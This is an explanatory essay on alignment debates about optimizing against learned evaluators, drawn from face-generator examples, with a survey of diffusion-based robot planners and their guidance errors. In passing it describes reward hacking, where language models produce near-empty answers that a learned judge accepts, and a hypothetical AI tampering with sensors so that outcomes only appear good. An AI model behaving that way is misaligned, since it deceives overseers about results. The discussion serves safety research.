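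The most probable face has no glasses, beard, freckles or earrings, nor any of sixteen other details. Most other pictures lack these details too, so the classifier labels this face as something else. The picture with the highest score has all twenty. The classifier is right that this picture is a face, because its probabilities are exact, but the face is not typical. A real classifier also makes errors, so its highest-scoring picture may not be a face at all.

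Foster's picture doesn't quite belong in any of the three rows. StyleGAN2 makes each picture from a random code, and Foster's method sets every number in the code to zero, its most probable value. The most probable code need not give the most probable picture, because the generator spreads some regions of codes over many pictures and squeezes others into a few. In one dimension, the density of the picture $G(z)$ is the density of the code $z$ divided by the slope $|G'(z)|$. The zero code is also unlike the codes the generator normally receives. Those codes consist of 512 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and nearly all of them lie about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ units from zero.

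In other domains, the most probable item is useless. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, said in the same discussion that the most probable essay under a language model is a single word or, after adjusting for length, one word repeated over and over.

### Whether an agent needs the maximum

Gao defended Soares's reading. Someone who wants a really good essay gets little help from a model of typical essays and needs a reliable way to tell which essays are good. A face generator only has to match the faces in its training data, but a function that rates possible futures has the much harder task of staying accurate while an agent searches for the highest-rated one.

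Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, agreed with Grace. In his view, maximizing a classifier's score for "good essay" doesn't produce good essays, just as maximizing a score for "face" doesn't produce good faces. He argued that good essays come from sampling the distribution of essays *given* that they are good, using a model of essays together with an evaluator. Modern image generators do this with pictures, and Cannell suggested that an AI could plan the same way, with a generative model that proposes realistic futures and an evaluator that steers it.

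Gao accepted that a prior keeps guided pictures realistic, but pointed out that it does so by trading quality for typicality. The face example makes the trade visible. Suppose that we draw each picture with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\, e^{\lambda f(x)}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary sampling, and the average picture has 2 details. The average rises to 5.3 at $\lambda = 0.25$, 10.8 at 0.5, and 18.5 at 1, close to the maximum of 20. Sampling and maximizing are therefore two ends of a scale. Cannell noted the same trade-off in planning, where stronger guidance gives plans that score higher with the evaluator but are less realistic.

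Gao and Cannell disagreed about where on this scale an agent would have to work. Gao argued that people want powerful AI to do things nobody has done before, and that a planner that stays close to familiar plans would not find them. Cannell answered that developers can retrain the generative model on its own plans, so that new kinds of plan gradually become familiar, and that people imagine strange futures fairly easily. Retraining would help with novelty, but it could also make the evaluator's errors familiar to the model, which is partly how OpenAI's goblins spread.

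Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, argued that a system that only reproduces its training distribution will not exceed human performance. To exceed it, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning, which do push towards a high score. He also noted that the portraits Grace had shown came from a GAN, a generator trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. Searching for the picture that this second network rates as most likely to be real would probably produce something horrifying. Cannell replied that people don't run that search unless they want a horrifying picture.

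That is a good defence of image generators, but it is weaker for AI in general. Companies do train language models against learned judges, and some of these language models have ended up producing near-empty answers that the judge accepts.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, wrote a longer response to Grace. They thought the portraits showed only that AI can sample from an existing distribution. They argued that because there are no examples of superhuman performance to learn from, the obvious way to reach it is to optimize against an evaluator, and current evaluators don't withstand that optimization. They saw no other way to extend the face example to superhuman performance.

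Their response also makes precise when Grace is right about small errors. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of outcome $s$ and $U'(s)$ the value that an AI has learned, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s'$ is the outcome that the AI rates highest and $s^*$ is the best outcome, then

$$U(s') \;\ge\; U'(s') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

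The AI therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it searches. If human values are fragile, they are not fragile in this sense.

The guarantee requires the error to be small for *every* outcome. Jenner and Treutlein expect learned values to be nearly right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few others. For example, training may not distinguish a world in which things go well from one in which an AI has tampered with the sensors so that things only appear to go well. The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels had this kind of error, typically about 0.1 for real images but 99 for the highest-scoring image. Generated portraits can't reveal such errors because they are samples of ordinary faces.

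Foster had already defended Grace by pointing out that Grace never claimed classifiers withstand a determined search, only that learned models don't omit important features in the way Yudkowsky's example suggests. The portraits support this narrower claim, but they don't show whether an AI that has learned a good model of human values would use it to choose its actions, which Habryka considered the real difficulty.

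### A generator trained without people

Gao made a testable prediction about a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except those with faces. If a classifier were used to guide the model towards faces, he expected that getting good faces, rather than weird or nightmarish ones, would be very fiddly or impossible.

The developers of the image generator GLIDE had nearly run this test in 2021, when they removed pictures of people from its training data to make a version that was safe to release. In a check of 1,024 pictures, their filter missed none that showed people. They could not get the resulting 300-million-parameter model to produce a recognizable human.

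They then steered it with the public CLIP model, whose own training data included many people. Given the caption "a happy person", the combination produced some face-like objects, and a few of the pictures had recognizable expressions. When the same program steered a public diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the pictures were often more recognizable.

Guidance brought back something like a face, but apparently not good faces, much as Gao later predicted. This is only weak support for the prediction, though. The filtered model also did worse than an unfiltered one of the same size on orange triangles and recycling symbols, which the filter had not removed, so it may have been a poorer generator in general. Public CLIP was also unsuited to noisy pictures of any subject. The filter may also have missed some pictures of people, since the developers had started with several hundred million pictures.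 A cleaner test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included faces, and steer both with the same classifier trained on noisy pictures.

### Planning by removing noise

Diffuser, a planner that uses a diffusion model, had appeared earlier in 2022, though Cannell was not sure whether anyone had tried this approach. Much work has followed. These planners treat a plan as a table of numbers, in which each column lists the state of, say, a robot and the action it takes at one time step. A diffusion model learns from recorded behaviour which tables are likely. To plan, the program starts with a table of noise, fixes the first state to the robot's present one and removes the noise step by step. The robot carries out the first action, and then the program plans again.

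As Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, explain, the aim is to sample from

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{J(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a plan, $p(\tau)$ its probability under the diffusion model and $J(\tau)$ the total reward it would earn. This has the same form as the weighting in the face example, with reward in place of the classifier's score. A separate network estimates the reward of half-noisy plans, and its input gradient shifts each step, as in classifier guidance.

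Lee and Choi found a flaw that remains even if this network is perfectly trained. A noisy plan could turn into many different finished plans, and the usual training teaches the network to predict their average reward. Sampling from $\tilde p$ requires the gradient of a different quantity, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{J}]$. If a noisy plan is equally likely to end with a reward of 0 or 4, the average is 2, but the correct quantity is about 3.3. The gradients also differ, and Lee and Choi derive that, for some noisy plans, the difference grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the plan. Long plans for complicated robots are therefore the most exposed to this error. The wrong gradient can push a plan away from the recorded data and towards one that the robot cannot carry out, such as a route through a wall. However, the bound describes a worst case and doesn't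 show how often this happens.

To keep plans feasible, Lee and Choi pull each one back towards the data. After every guided step, the program estimates the finished plan, looks up the most similar recorded plans, adds noise to them and finds the few directions in which they mainly vary. It then removes the part of the guided plan that lies outside those directions. Lee and Choi report better results on standard tests, particularly one in which a simulated ant-like robot navigates a maze. The method also enforces the typicality that worried Gao, because a plan can differ from the recorded ones only in the ways they already differ from each other.

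A milder correction alternates between guidance and the prior. After a guided step, the planner in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* adds noise to the plan and removes it again, which makes the plan more realistic. The paper combines this with a search that drops poor candidates early or backtracks from them. More search improved performance in large mazes and robot locomotion, so optimizing harder can help a planner if the prior keeps correcting it.

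Another approach adds a second evaluator. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, a 2026 paper, guides each step with both a reward model and a learned model of how actions change the state, which is meant to keep plans physically consistent. This should rule out some impossible plans, but both models are learned from the same data, so they may be unreliable for the same unfamiliar plans.

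*Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a guide which adds up rewards only as far as the plan extends can overestimate a plan's value, even when the plan is realistic. Suppose one route earns 5 points within the planned steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns 2 within them and 100 later. The guide steers towards the first route. Keeping plans close to the data would not correct this mistake, because both routes are feasible. The paper instead changes the guide to account for what happens after the plan ends.

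### Choosing among ordinary plans

A planner can also do without guidance. In the largest comparison so far, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models on simulated robot tasks. One of their methods generates several plans without guidance and uses a learned critic to pick the best. This mostly beat classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance, although nearly all earlier diffusion planners had used one or the other.

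This result supports Cannell, since the planner samples realistic plans and searches only a little. An exception that supports Gao is a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm, where selection did slightly worse than classifier-free guidance. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the recorded behaviour in the kitchen was mediocre, while the maze data contained many near-optimal runs. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the data.

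Simple arithmetic makes the hypothesis plausible. If 10% of ordinary plans are good, 50 samples will include at least one good plan 99.5% of the time. If only 0.1% are good, that chance falls below 5%, so even a perfect critic will usually have no good plan to choose. The planner then needs either far more samples or guidance from its evaluator.

Lu and colleagues judged the planners by the reward the robots earned. This is the right measure of success, but it doesn't show how much each method overestimated the value of its plans. Comparing the critic's estimate with the reward earned as guidance becomes stronger would show this.

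The tests of guidance have also been fairly easy. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) observes that most of them used tasks with expert demonstrations, or guides with a single peak. On harder tasks, diffusion planners often get stuck near familiar plans and miss better ones further away. The paper's method therefore searches over a tree of different plans, though users still have to choose how strongly the guide pulls.
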